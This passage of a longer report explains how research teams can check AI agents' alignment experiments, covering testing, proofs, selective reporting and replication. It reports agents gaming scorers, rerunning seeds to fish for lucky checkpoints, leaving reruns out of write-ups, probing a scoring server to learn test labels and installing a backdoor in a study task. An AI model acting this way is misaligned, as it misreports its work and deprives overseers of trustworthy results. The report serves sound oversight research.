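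Saved reference outputs are a stronger check. Before the agent starts, the team runs the old code on fixed inputs and saves the results. Afterwards, it runs the new code on the same inputs and compares the results item by item. In the deception experiment, the team would save the verdict on each of the 5,000 answers. Saving only the deception rate is not enough, because a change that flips 50 deceptive verdicts to honest and 50 honest ones to deceptive leaves the rate at 30%. The inputs should include awkward cases such as empty answers and garbled labels.

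Matching almost all of the recorded outputs may not be enough. Hong and colleagues found that 58% of the completed migrations matched at least 99% of the recorded outputs, but only 26% matched all of them. If 1% of the 5,000 verdicts change in the same direction, the rate moves by one percentage point, which is half the effect the team is trying to measure.

Reference outputs cover only the inputs somebody thought to save. Differential testing runs the old and new code on the same inputs, including new ones that a program or an agent generates. It needs no stored answers, but the old code and its libraries must still run. The six agents in the study by Hong and colleagues worked this way. To reject a migration, an agent had to supply a test that passed on the original and failed three times in a row on the new version. The agents rejected 60 of the 88 migrations that had matched every recorded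 output, typically within 17 minutes. In one case, an extra space in a request sent an uploaded file to the wrong part of the program.

Differential testing of a tally script takes almost no compute. A program can feed both versions thousands of random lists of labels, some of them nonsense, and would find the new rule for garbled labels within seconds. Comparing two versions of the training code takes far more compute.

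Metamorphic testing can reveal a mistake that two versions share, which running them side by side (differential testing) cannot. It checks how the output responds to a known change in the input. Shuffling the answers should leave the deception rate unchanged, and entering every answer twice should double the count of deceptive answers. A more revealing test swaps all the "deceptive" and "honest" labels and checks that the deception rates before and after the swap add up to 100%. With 1,400 deceptive, 3,500 honest and 100 garbled labels, the old script counts 1,500 deceptive answers before the swap and 3,600 after it, which add up to 102%. The new script counts 1,400 and 3,500, or 98%. Both versions fail, which shows that neither treats garbled labels neutrally. Two versions can pass these tests and still differ, so the tests work best alongside differential testing.

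An AI model can also read the edited lines and judge whether they change behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues gave a small open model 217 refactorings made by Rope. This led them to 13 distinct bugs, and developers accepted 12 of their reports. The model also raised false alarms, and because it saw only the edited lines, it could miss effects elsewhere in the project. A model's judgement can therefore be a reason to write a test, but it can't replace the test.

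### Machine-checked proof

All of these checks test only a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover every one. Someone first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A program called a proof checker then checks each step of an argument that the code meets the specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI models are well suited to writing these proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the models write nonsense along the way.

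Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. The researchers started from 239 existing fuzz tests, which feed generated data to a library to see whether it fails. They turned each test into a specification that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million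 lines and that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

A proof that a program never crashes does little to show that refactoring left the experiment unchanged. The reorganised tally script, for example, never crashes. Ordinary software has the same problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules it should follow, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

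Two other parts of the October work come closer to behaviour preservation. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published specification. The project also produced a new interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows the rules of the standard interpreter. As a further check, both interpreters ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and their results agreed 99.95% of the time. That rate implies about 850 disagreements, which were known edge cases according to OpenNET.

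A proof is only as informative as its specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write small programs using a published method that relies on the verification tool Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no condition on their result, and only 1.9% had a condition linked to the separate specification. The published method did not require such conditions, so omitting them did not violate the model's instructions, but the acceptance rate alone would have misled a reader.

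In the researchers' system, every accepted program had a linked condition, but 11–15% still failed hidden tests. A condition can be too weak to rule out a wrong program. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list, but the condition only requires a number that is not negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

Refactoring avoids part of this problem because the old code can serve as the specification. The proof must show that the old and new tally scripts return the same verdicts for every list of labels. The scripts differ on garbled labels, so a sound checker would accept no such proof. This method is realistic for a short script but not for the whole experiment, because nobody has a formal description of how the labelling model judges an answer. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, makes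 the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

The team also has to trust the proof software. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found a bug that made the proof checker Lean display a short, invalid proof of the theorem as correct. The bug was in a function that splits text, outside the small core that Lean relies on to check proofs, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A team should therefore record the checker's version along with the proof, as it would for any other library.

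### Who may change the tests

An agent often has a legitimate reason to edit tests during a refactoring. If it splits a function in two, a test that calls the old function will fail even though the program behaves as before. *SemaDiff* (2026) notes that tests often depend on the structures that refactoring alters. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) describes the same weakness in coding benchmarks, where overly narrow tests enforce implementation details and reject correct solutions.

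An agent that misunderstands the code will write the misunderstanding into the tests. If it believes that garbled labels should count as honest, it will update the expected total from 1,500 to 1,400, and the test will pass. If a later agent restores the original rule, the test will fail, and that agent may reintroduce the mistake.

Having a second agent write the tests is a limited safeguard if both agents run on the same model. In the system that Vempaty and colleagues built, one agent wrote the specifications and another wrote the code. Both used Claude Opus 4.7, and some of the accepted programs were wrong. Two copies of a model may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. The old code is a better source of expected results because it produced the numbers that the team wants to compare with. The team can record its outputs before the agent begins refactoring.

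The team can reasonably let the agent propose changes to tests of internal functions, but not to tests that start from a file of labels and end with a rate. Refactoring never requires a change to the second kind, so a request to edit one is a warning that the agent may be changing the experiment. The team should store these tests and the reference outputs where the agent has no write access, under the same approval rules as the scorer. Hong and colleagues went further and kept their tests in a separate environment that the agents could not read, although the agents could still run the original project and compare their work with it.

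Behavioural tests cannot show that the agent refactored the code, because the old code passes them too. In 30 of the 520 runs in Hong and colleagues' study, the agent's code passed every recorded check even though the agent had not completed the migration. An unfinished refactoring of this kind doesn't harm an experiment's results, but someone still has to read the code to see whether the refactoring achieved anything.

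### When the results are random

The team can compare much of an experiment exactly between two versions of the code. Tallying saved model answers and their labels involves no randomness, so a single changed verdict shows that the versions differ. For training, the team can fix the seed and compare the first few batches and weight updates, allowing for small rounding differences. The new shuffle is supposed to change the order of the examples, but the team can still check that each example appears exactly once in every pass through the data.

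To find out whether the new shuffle changes the deception rate, however, the team has to train several models with each version and compare the averages. Suppose it trains three with each, and a standard test finds no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that the rate is unchanged. With a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two averages of three has a standard deviation of √(2/3), or about 0.8 points. At the usual 5% level, the averages must differ by at least 1.6 points to count as significantly different. If the new code shifted the rate by one point, the test would miss it about 77% of the time. It would miss a shift of two points, as large as the whole reported effect, about 31% of the time.

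A significance test assumes that the versions are the same and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test instead assumes that they differ by a meaningful amount and looks for evidence that they don't. The team first chooses the largest difference it is willing to ignore, here 1 point. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new rate is at least a point higher and one to rule out that it is at least a point lower. It concludes that the versions are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

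The number of runs follows from the two kinds of error the team wants to limit. With n runs per version, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n) points. Each one-sided test should wrongly succeed at most 5% of the time, which requires a distance of 1.645 standard deviations on a bell curve. If the versions are truly identical, the team wants both tests to succeed at least 80% of the time. Each can then fail 10% of the time, which adds another 1.282 standard deviations. The margin of 1 point has to cover both distances:

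1 = (1.645 + 1.282) × √(2/n), so n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² ≈ 17.1

The team therefore needs about 18 runs per version, or 36 in total. It can then declare the versions equivalent if their averages are within about 0.45 points of each other. Three runs per version would not be enough even if the averages were identical, because the uncertainty of 1.3 points on either side is larger than the margin.

A margin of one point is generous when the reported improvement is only two points, but a stricter margin requires many more runs. A margin of half a point requires about 69 runs per version. Even with the one-point margin, if the new code actually shifts the rate by half a point, the team needs about 50 runs per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the shift is below one point.

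Training and scoring both methods with the new code often takes less compute than testing whether the new code gives results equivalent to the old code's. Five runs of each method are enough to make a two-point gap between them unlikely to be chance, and any shift that affects both equally cancels out. The team needs an equivalence test mainly when it wants to keep comparing new results with many old ones that would take too much compute to repeat.

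## Pruning results without biasing the finding

Some pruning of an agent's runs is unavoidable, but "pruning" can refer to four acts, each of which can undermine a finding in a different way.

| Act | When it is legitimate | What has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | The team needs the space, and no likely check requires the file | The file's hash, the record of its run, and the saved answers and labels |
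| Excluding runs from the analysis | A rule written before the scores existed covers the run, and the team applies it to every method | The run, its score, the rule, and the result with the run included |
| Choosing which result to report | The report discloses the choice, or a new test checks the chosen result | The number of attempts, all their scores, and the reason for the choice |
| Condensing a history into a summary | The full logs are too long to read | The logs, a link to them from each statement, and any failures or conflicting results |

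Deleting trained weights frees the most space, and the team can often delete them safely if it keeps the models' answers. At 200 words each, 5,000 answers fill about 6 MB, and a reviewer can still apply a different scorer to them. But the reviewer can't give a deleted model new prompts, so the team should keep the weights that produced its main results.

Excluding a run is easiest to defend when the reason, such as a broken machine, has nothing to do with the result. A crash during training is a harder case. If the new method makes training unstable, and the unstable runs would have produced more deceptive models, leaving them out makes the method look better than it is. The report should at least include how many runs crashed, since anyone who wants to use the method needs to know that.

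Reporting a single chosen result usually distorts a finding more than excluding a few runs does. If ten runs average 30% with a standard deviation of 1 point, dropping the three highest lowers the average to about 29.5%, but reporting only the lowest gives about 28.5%.

### The best of twenty

Suppose the agent in the deception experiment tries 20 variants of the new method, trains one model with each, and reports the lowest rate. None of the variants is any better than ordinary training, so each run varies around 30% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the variation follows a bell curve, the expected lowest rate among n runs is

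E[lowest] = μ − σ × eₙ

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and eₙ is the expected largest value among n draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws, eₙ is about 1.87, so the expected lowest rate is 30 − 1.87, or about 28.1%. Selection alone therefore produces almost the whole reported gain of two points, although the 28.1% is neither fabricated nor misattributed.

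| Runs tried | Expected lowest rate | Chance that at least one is 28% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 28.8% | 11% |
| 20 | 28.1% | 37% |
| 50 | 27.8% | 68% |
| 200 | 27.3% | 99% |

Rerunning the chosen variant with a new seed exposes the problem. Without the lucky seed, the expected result is again 30%, and the chance of getting 28.1% or lower is only about 3%. If the team does five new runs and accepts the variant only when their average is below 29%, it will wrongly accept a useless variant about 1.3% of the time and wrongly reject one whose true rate is 28% equally often. With a single new run, both errors happen about 16% of the time. The new average has to exclude the original run, because the agent picked that run for being low.

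The search may still have been worthwhile. Suppose the variants do differ slightly, with true rates that vary around 30% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest of the 20 measured rates would then average about 27.9%, while that variant's true rate would average about 29.6%. Picking the lowest score was a sensible way to find a promising variant, but its measured advantage over the 30% average is about five times its true advantage.

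Retesting with new seeds can miss some kinds of luck. If the agent scored all 20 variants on the same 5,000 prompts, the chosen one may happen to suit those prompts. It will then do well on them again with new seeds, so only a test on new prompts can detect this.

### Reruns in InnovationEval

Agents have used this kind of selection when an honest improvement was hard to find. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can discover new machine learning techniques. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong baseline to beat. Epoch AI compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

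When both agents struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs so that chance could make a useless method look better. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the metrics, while Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

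Fable 5's claimed improvement turned out to be noise. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after two corrections. Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, because Sol's made training much slower, and excluded gains that did not come from a legitimate change to the method. The 15% combines both corrections, so it is unclear from that figure how much of the drop was due to selection.

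Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. The test covered only one technique for improving capabilities, so it can't show how common such reruns are in alignment research.

Fresh runs can also separate real progress from luck at a larger scale. In another machine learning project, Fable tried to speed up training on CIFAR, a standard dataset of small images. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, an audit divided the claimed speedups into legitimate improvements and gaming of the task's rules, and the solution's score was based on 200 reruns. Averaging 200 runs reduces the noise to about a fourteenth of what it would be in a single run.

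### Arcadia Impact's alignment runs

The closest evidence from alignment research comes from three case studies that Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, published in August 2026. In each, a group of four to six Claude agents worked on a task, typically for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred "findings", each with a hypothesis and a result. A hidden measure scored every submission, and a leaderboard displayed the scores. The agents could read one another's work.

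To question an agent during a run, the researchers copied its conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve, so the original agent could carry on undisturbed. Another model then rated how well the copy's answer and behaviour matched the purpose of the task.

One group had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The questioning revealed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and that another had stopped using the public measure and was optimising the hidden one directly. A third had decided that the hidden measure was mostly noise and tried to exploit the noise by making more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row.

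A rising best score is weak evidence of progress when the measure is noisy. Among n equally good submissions, the expected number that set a new record, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A leaderboard with 200 submissions would therefore show about six records on average even if nobody had improved anything. The gains on the concept task may not all be noise, but the team would need fresh runs to tell how much of the rise was real.

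Noise did more damage in a task with a weaker measure. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had "parasitised" the AI safety community, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out how the judges behaved and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky score. When the researchers told them to do good science instead, they prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. A second attempt, with a different Claude model and without that intervention, had a similar result. One agent started collecting real data after restarting with a fresh context, but it went back to pursuing a higher score as soon as it lost first place. The researchers note that assigning the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

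The most successful run was one in which the agents soon had no way to raise their score. Their task was to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, that would survive further training. Their submissions reached the maximum score almost at once. The agents then devised harder tests for themselves and found a method that passed them. A repeat with one agent fewer produced much the same behaviour. The researchers think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer improve their score. The three tasks differed in many other ways, though, so this is a hypothesis, not a measured effect of removing the score.

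This run also shows that condensing results can fail even when nobody hides anything. As the agents worked, their descriptions drifted into private shorthand, and one typical title described a result that "completes the keying x meta 2x2". A reader could not learn what the agents had tried even from a complete list of such titles. A team could require agents to state in ordinary words, for every finding, what they changed, what they compared it with and what happened. It could also test each description by asking another agent to reproduce the method from the description alone.

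Questioning the agents mid-run was useful because they often answered frankly, but asking an agent about its goals may change its answer. The submissions are firmer evidence, because a program can detect ten nearly identical configurations in a row without questioning the agent.

### Selection before and after the instructions

Some earlier research systems were designed to let test scores influence the choice of results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two open-source systems that take machine learning research from idea to finished paper. Both generate several candidate experiments and use a scoring step to decide which to pursue or report. The researchers gave this step sets of five candidates whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order, then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else.

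| System | Chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores | Chose the one with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, falling to 43.5% after the reversal | 1%, rising to 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82%, falling to 31.5% | 0%, rising to 49% |

A bad test score is a good reason to distrust a candidate, but once test scores have influenced the choice, the chosen candidate's score is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on new data.

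Luo and colleagues also had an AI model look for this bias in 200 projects, half of which contained it. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time. It found 67% of the biased projects instead of 32%, with about as many false alarms. These percentages are mainly of historical interest because the models are now far out of date. But a paper that omits its failed attempts still gives a reviewer little evidence of the bias.

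A careful reader may suspect that results were selectively reported but be unable to prove it. According to R&D World, a reviewer of one of the agent-written papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* thought that paper's results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

The wording of the task matters too. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated economic data that contained no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test of a question fixed in advance would find a significant effect 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had considered, but this did not solve the problem because they had also used the data to choose those analyses.

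*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found much less selection. Two coding agents were told to look for defensible analyses that best fitted a given hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both changes could easily be chance. One agent did change its verdicts, in one case by stretching the threshold for significance. These agents may have had less room to select results because they had to test a stated hypothesis, while those in the other study were asked for any compelling finding, though the two studies also differ in other ways. Asking an agent "Does this method lower the deception rate?" is therefore probably safer than asking it to find a method that does.

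### Recording attempts and exclusions

The basic remedy for selective reporting is to register every run, and the platform's signed log can serve as the register. It is harder to decide what counts as an attempt. A ten-step run to check that the code works doesn't count. But an agent that trains a single model, scores it at 20 points during training and reports the lowest rate has made 20 attempts, though they inflate the result less than 20 separate runs would because neighbouring scores are similar. The register should therefore include every use of the scorer as well as every run. This takes little storage, but somebody has to label the debugging runs so that the other entries are easy to find.

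Reporting the number of attempts takes almost no effort and lets readers adjust for it. If the baseline is firmly established at 30%, a single run has to fall to about 28.4% to be significantly lower at the 5% level, while the lowest of 20 independent runs has to fall to about 27.2%. This adjustment is too strict if the variants are nearly the same, and too lenient if the agent also tried several scorers or prompt sets without counting them.

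Excluded runs also belong in the register, marked as excluded, with the reason given. Current software rarely shows them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to its main score. Most dropped failures without a visible count, and others silently counted them in the score. Such rules can change a score by more than the effect under study. When Masters and colleagues changed only the rule for turning saved outputs into a score, some scores moved by as much as 20.9 percentage points.

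The proposed remedy is a package that contains the complete record of each run, the rules behind every reported score and a "drops manifest". The manifest lists which parts of the record the analysis used, which runs it filtered out and what information it condensed. In the deception experiment, it would list the two runs that the tally script excluded as unstable, and show that the reported rate did not distinguish garbled labels from honest ones. Another researcher could then restore the runs or count the labels differently without training anything.

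Keeping full records also lets people ask questions the original team did not think of. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public records of GAP, a project on the safe use of tools by AI agents. In 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe, the agent had made a forbidden tool call. They could not have found this from a table of safety scores alone. Full records take up storage and pose some risk to privacy, so the team can also state in the package which parts it has withheld and why.

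### Committing to rules in advance

An agent that marks its exclusions can still invent a convenient reason for them. The team can prevent that by preregistering the experiment, which means recording its hypothesis, methods and analysis before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments that measure how AI models behave, as the deception experiment does. The plan specifies the exact model versions, prompts and settings, the main outcome, and the test that will decide the question. It also specifies how to handle malformed or refused responses, so the team would have decided how to treat garbled labels before anyone knew which choice favoured the new method.

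Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment to show how much freedom researchers otherwise have. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the model, the prompt and similar choices. A researcher could have picked three models that gave the same result and presented them as evidence that the effect was general.

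In research on people, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This may be because preregistration reduces bias, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways. Nobody has yet measured how much preregistration helps when agents run alignment experiments. Preregistration also takes planning, and a rule set in advance may turn out to be bad. If an unforeseen fault affects two runs, the team can still exclude them, provided it discloses the change and reports the result with and without them.

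The plan should also specify when the agent will stop. An agent that keeps launching useless runs until one comes out at 28% or lower will eventually get that result, after 44 runs on average.

Limiting how often an agent can use the scorer removes only part of the gain from luck. Cutting attempts from 200 to 20 lowers the expected gain from 2.7 points to 1.9, and a limit strict enough to remove most of it would also prevent an honest agent from learning which ideas work. It may be better to allow unlimited submissions but have the leaderboard show the average score of all near-duplicates, so that resubmitting the same method brings its score closer to its true value. Someone still has to decide which submissions count as duplicates, and agents may disguise them with trivial changes.

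A final held-out test avoids much of this problem because the agent gets no score from it while it works. Arcadia Impact's hidden measure did not serve this purpose, because it scored every submission. The team in the deception experiment could set aside half of its 5,000 prompts and use them once, on the chosen variant and the baseline. The smaller sample would make the result less precise. For a rate of 30%, the standard error from the choice of prompts alone rises from about 0.65 percentage points with 5,000 prompts to about 0.92 with 2,500. If the variant fails and the team tests the runner-up on the same prompts, the team has to report that test as a second attempt.

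Telling an agent about the final test may not change how it searches. One developer told Claude Fable that hidden images would decide its final score in an image-processing task and allowed it 20 submissions. The last 13 were the same algorithm with different random seeds. Testing on the hidden images would have kept those seeds from inflating the final score, but the agent still wasted most of its submissions.

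*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, combined several of these remedies. Before the formal test, the researchers fixed the dataset, the scoring rules and the stopping conditions. They limited the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. They also ruled that once they had seen the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and present the result as independent confirmation.

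### Can exploratory work have a plan?

Many researchers object that exploration cannot be specified in advance. An agent looking for a way to reduce deception chooses its next variant after seeing how the last one did, so it would either ignore a list of 20 variants written on the first day or be held back by it. Arcadia Impact's backdoor run supports the objection, since the agents did their best work after replacing the measure they were given.

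Only the final claim needs a fixed plan. The agent can explore freely as long as the register records what it tries. When it has a promising variant, the team freezes the code, the scorer and the exclusion rules, writes down what result would count as an improvement, and tests the variant with new seeds and new prompts. Five runs each of the variant and the baseline add ten runs to the 20 exploratory ones. Vaccaro likewise asks researchers to label exploratory work and report it separately from tests of a stated hypothesis.

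The plan can include rules for some decisions that depend on earlier results. Vaccaro gives the example of making a task easier if accuracy in a pilot study is very low, or harder if it is very high. The deception team could decide in advance to revise the labelling instructions and relabel both models' answers if more than 1% of labels are garbled.

Researchers could still explore for weeks and then preregister only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore has a question about how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, though Vaccaro concedes that they can lie about it. Using new runs and new prompts for the final test limits what they gain from lying, because a lucky seed or a good fit to the old prompts won't help.

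Another objection is that preregistration is pointless because experiments on AI models are cheap enough for anyone to check a result by repeating it. Vaccaro replies that low cost also makes it easier to search for a result without disclosing the search, and that published code reproduces only the version its authors chose to publish. When experiments are cheap, researchers also have less excuse for skipping a confirmatory run.

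If new data are unavailable, the team may be able to replay the agent's search. Gunsilius and colleagues developed this method for statistical analyses. They reset the agent, rerun it on many random subsamples of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also apply that analysis to every subsample to see where it looks favourable. The ratio λ is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsamples, divided by the rate across all subsamples.

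This ratio corrects the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the reported one if there is no effect. For an analysis fixed in advance, the probability of a p-value of t or lower is t when there is no effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability among the cases in which the agent chose the analysis is

P(p ≤ t | chosen) = P(chosen | p ≤ t) × t / P(chosen) = λt

If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when it looks favourable, the correction changes a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It does not require the agent to be honest about its search, which helps because some agents selected results while claiming that they had not. But it assumes that no person steered the agent, and it takes many repeated agent runs. In an alignment experiment, each repeated run might also involve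 training new models, which would usually cost far more than testing the chosen variant again.

Sometimes even one fresh run is too expensive, for instance if training takes a month on thousands of chips. The team can then publish the 28% as an exploratory result, together with the number of variants it tried and all their scores, but it should not yet claim that the method reduces deception.

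## Rerunning, replicating and testing a finding in new conditions

Every way of repeating an experiment keeps some parts the same, and it can reveal errors only in the parts it changes. For example, a run with a new seed can show that a low deception rate was luck, but not that the scorer is faulty, because it uses the same scorer.

### What each kind of repetition can reveal

A rerun uses the original code and data, while a replication tests the same claim with new code, new data or both. In an independent reimplementation, one form of replication, somebody writes new code from the description without looking at the original. A transfer test checks the broader claim that the method also works on another model or in another setting.

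| Check | What changes | Errors it can reveal | Errors it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing, or only the seed | An invented number, a missing file or, with a new seed, a lucky run | A faulty scorer, a bug in the training code, unsuitable prompts |
| Independent reimplementation | The code | Bugs, and steps missing from the description | Unsuitable prompts, mistakes in the description |
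| Replication on new data | The prompts or the training examples | A method that suits only the original prompts | A faulty scorer, a bug in the training code |
| Transfer test | The model or the setting | A method that depends on a quirk of one model | A faulty scorer, if the team reuses it |

Most of these checks would reproduce the false finding that garbled labels caused in the deception experiment. A reviewer who reruns both measurements with the two recorded commits of the tally script would get 1,500 and 1,400 again. If the reviewer writes 5,000 new prompts and 2% of the labels are garbled again, the two-point gap would return. It would also return if the reviewer tests a different trained model and the labelling model garbles as many labels there. Writing a new tally script could expose the error, because its author would have to choose one rule for garbled labels and apply it to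 both methods.

A failed repetition is harder to interpret when more of the experiment has changed. If the same code, data and seed give 31% instead of 28%, the likely causes are a gap in the records or a difference in hardware. If another team writes new code, trains a different model and finds no improvement, the original result may have been luck, the new code may have a bug, or the method may work only on the first model. A team that wants to find an error should therefore change one part at a time.

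### Rerunning published code

Even a plain rerun often fails, in many cases because files or software are missing. Only 18% of the machine learning projects that Shen and colleagues checked with ReAgent reproduced the reported numbers, and only 8% of the biomedical notebooks did. A successful rerun also doesn't guarantee that the report describes the experiment correctly. Almost a quarter of ReAgent's successful reruns confirmed a number from an experiment that the report had misdescribed. Neither the projects nor the notebooks came from alignment research.

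Research agents that repeat their own work don't necessarily check it. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined nine systems that run the whole research loop without a person. In seven, the loop only did mechanical reruns. Only one system had an externally validated check on its results inside the loop, and that system predates agents built on language models.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers are more informative for alignment because both tested the agents' methods in new conditions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model with half a billion parameters judged which of two chat replies was better, and a stronger model with four billion had to learn the task from those unreliable judgments. The weak model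 stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score, called the performance gap recovered, is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy on test data, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

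Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they started with the researchers' code for the published methods and were free to invent others, while the two researchers only tuned existing ones.

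The agents never had the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server and get back a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data therefore worked as validation data, which is data for choosing between methods. Some of the 0.97 may come from selecting methods that happened to score well on this data, although selection is unlikely to explain all of such a large gain.

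### How the agents gamed the scorer

Besides always giving the most common answer in maths, the agents found several other ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Testing on new data would expose only some of them.

| What agents did | Would new test data expose it? |
|---|---|
| Tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next | Yes |
| Changed single predictions and watched the score to learn the correct labels | Yes |
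| Chose the most common answer to each maths problem | Only if common answers are less often right in the new data |
| Sorted code solutions by which AI model had written them | Only if the link between author and quality changes |
| Ran the code to see whether it worked, instead of having the student judge it | No, because this works on any code that runs |

An agent can easily learn a test item's label from the score by switching its prediction for that item. In a test with 1,000 items, one more correct prediction raises accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, so the new score shows which label is right. The agents used this method to get the labels of the five test items they were least sure of.

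Wen and colleagues had prepared for this kind of problem with test data from different sources, such as competition questions for the maths task. The shortcuts in maths and coding also worked on this data. A successful replication on new data can therefore confirm that a trick is reliable without showing that the student learned anything from its teacher.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries, but has not described how. It probably helped that the team kept the important logs outside the agents' workspaces, and that the agents' methods were still simple enough for people to understand and verify in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. Reading the method was essential because the score and the results on the extra test data both looked good.

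The team limited the damage by running the main search on chat replies, the task most resistant to shortcuts. It used maths and coding only to test whether finished methods would transfer.

### From small models to Claude

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on maths and coding. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, still double the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in maths but made performance worse in coding. It relied on guesses the strong model made before training, and those guesses were much less accurate for code.

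The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The full report identifies it as a method that scored 0.78 in the original search. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process. In the production test, the result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method that scored 0.97 seems not to have had a production test, although Anthropic's announcement calls the tested method the agents' "most effective" and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed.

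The method may still be useful, even though its gain was within the noise. The researchers tried only one simple way of reading the large model's preferences, and the signal it gave was too weak to correct many labels. They suspect a richer way might work. But the result does show that a high score on two small models is weak evidence that a method will improve a large one.

### Ten alignment failures

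In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) included more tests of this kind in the design. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method was allowed about half an hour on one chip to train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

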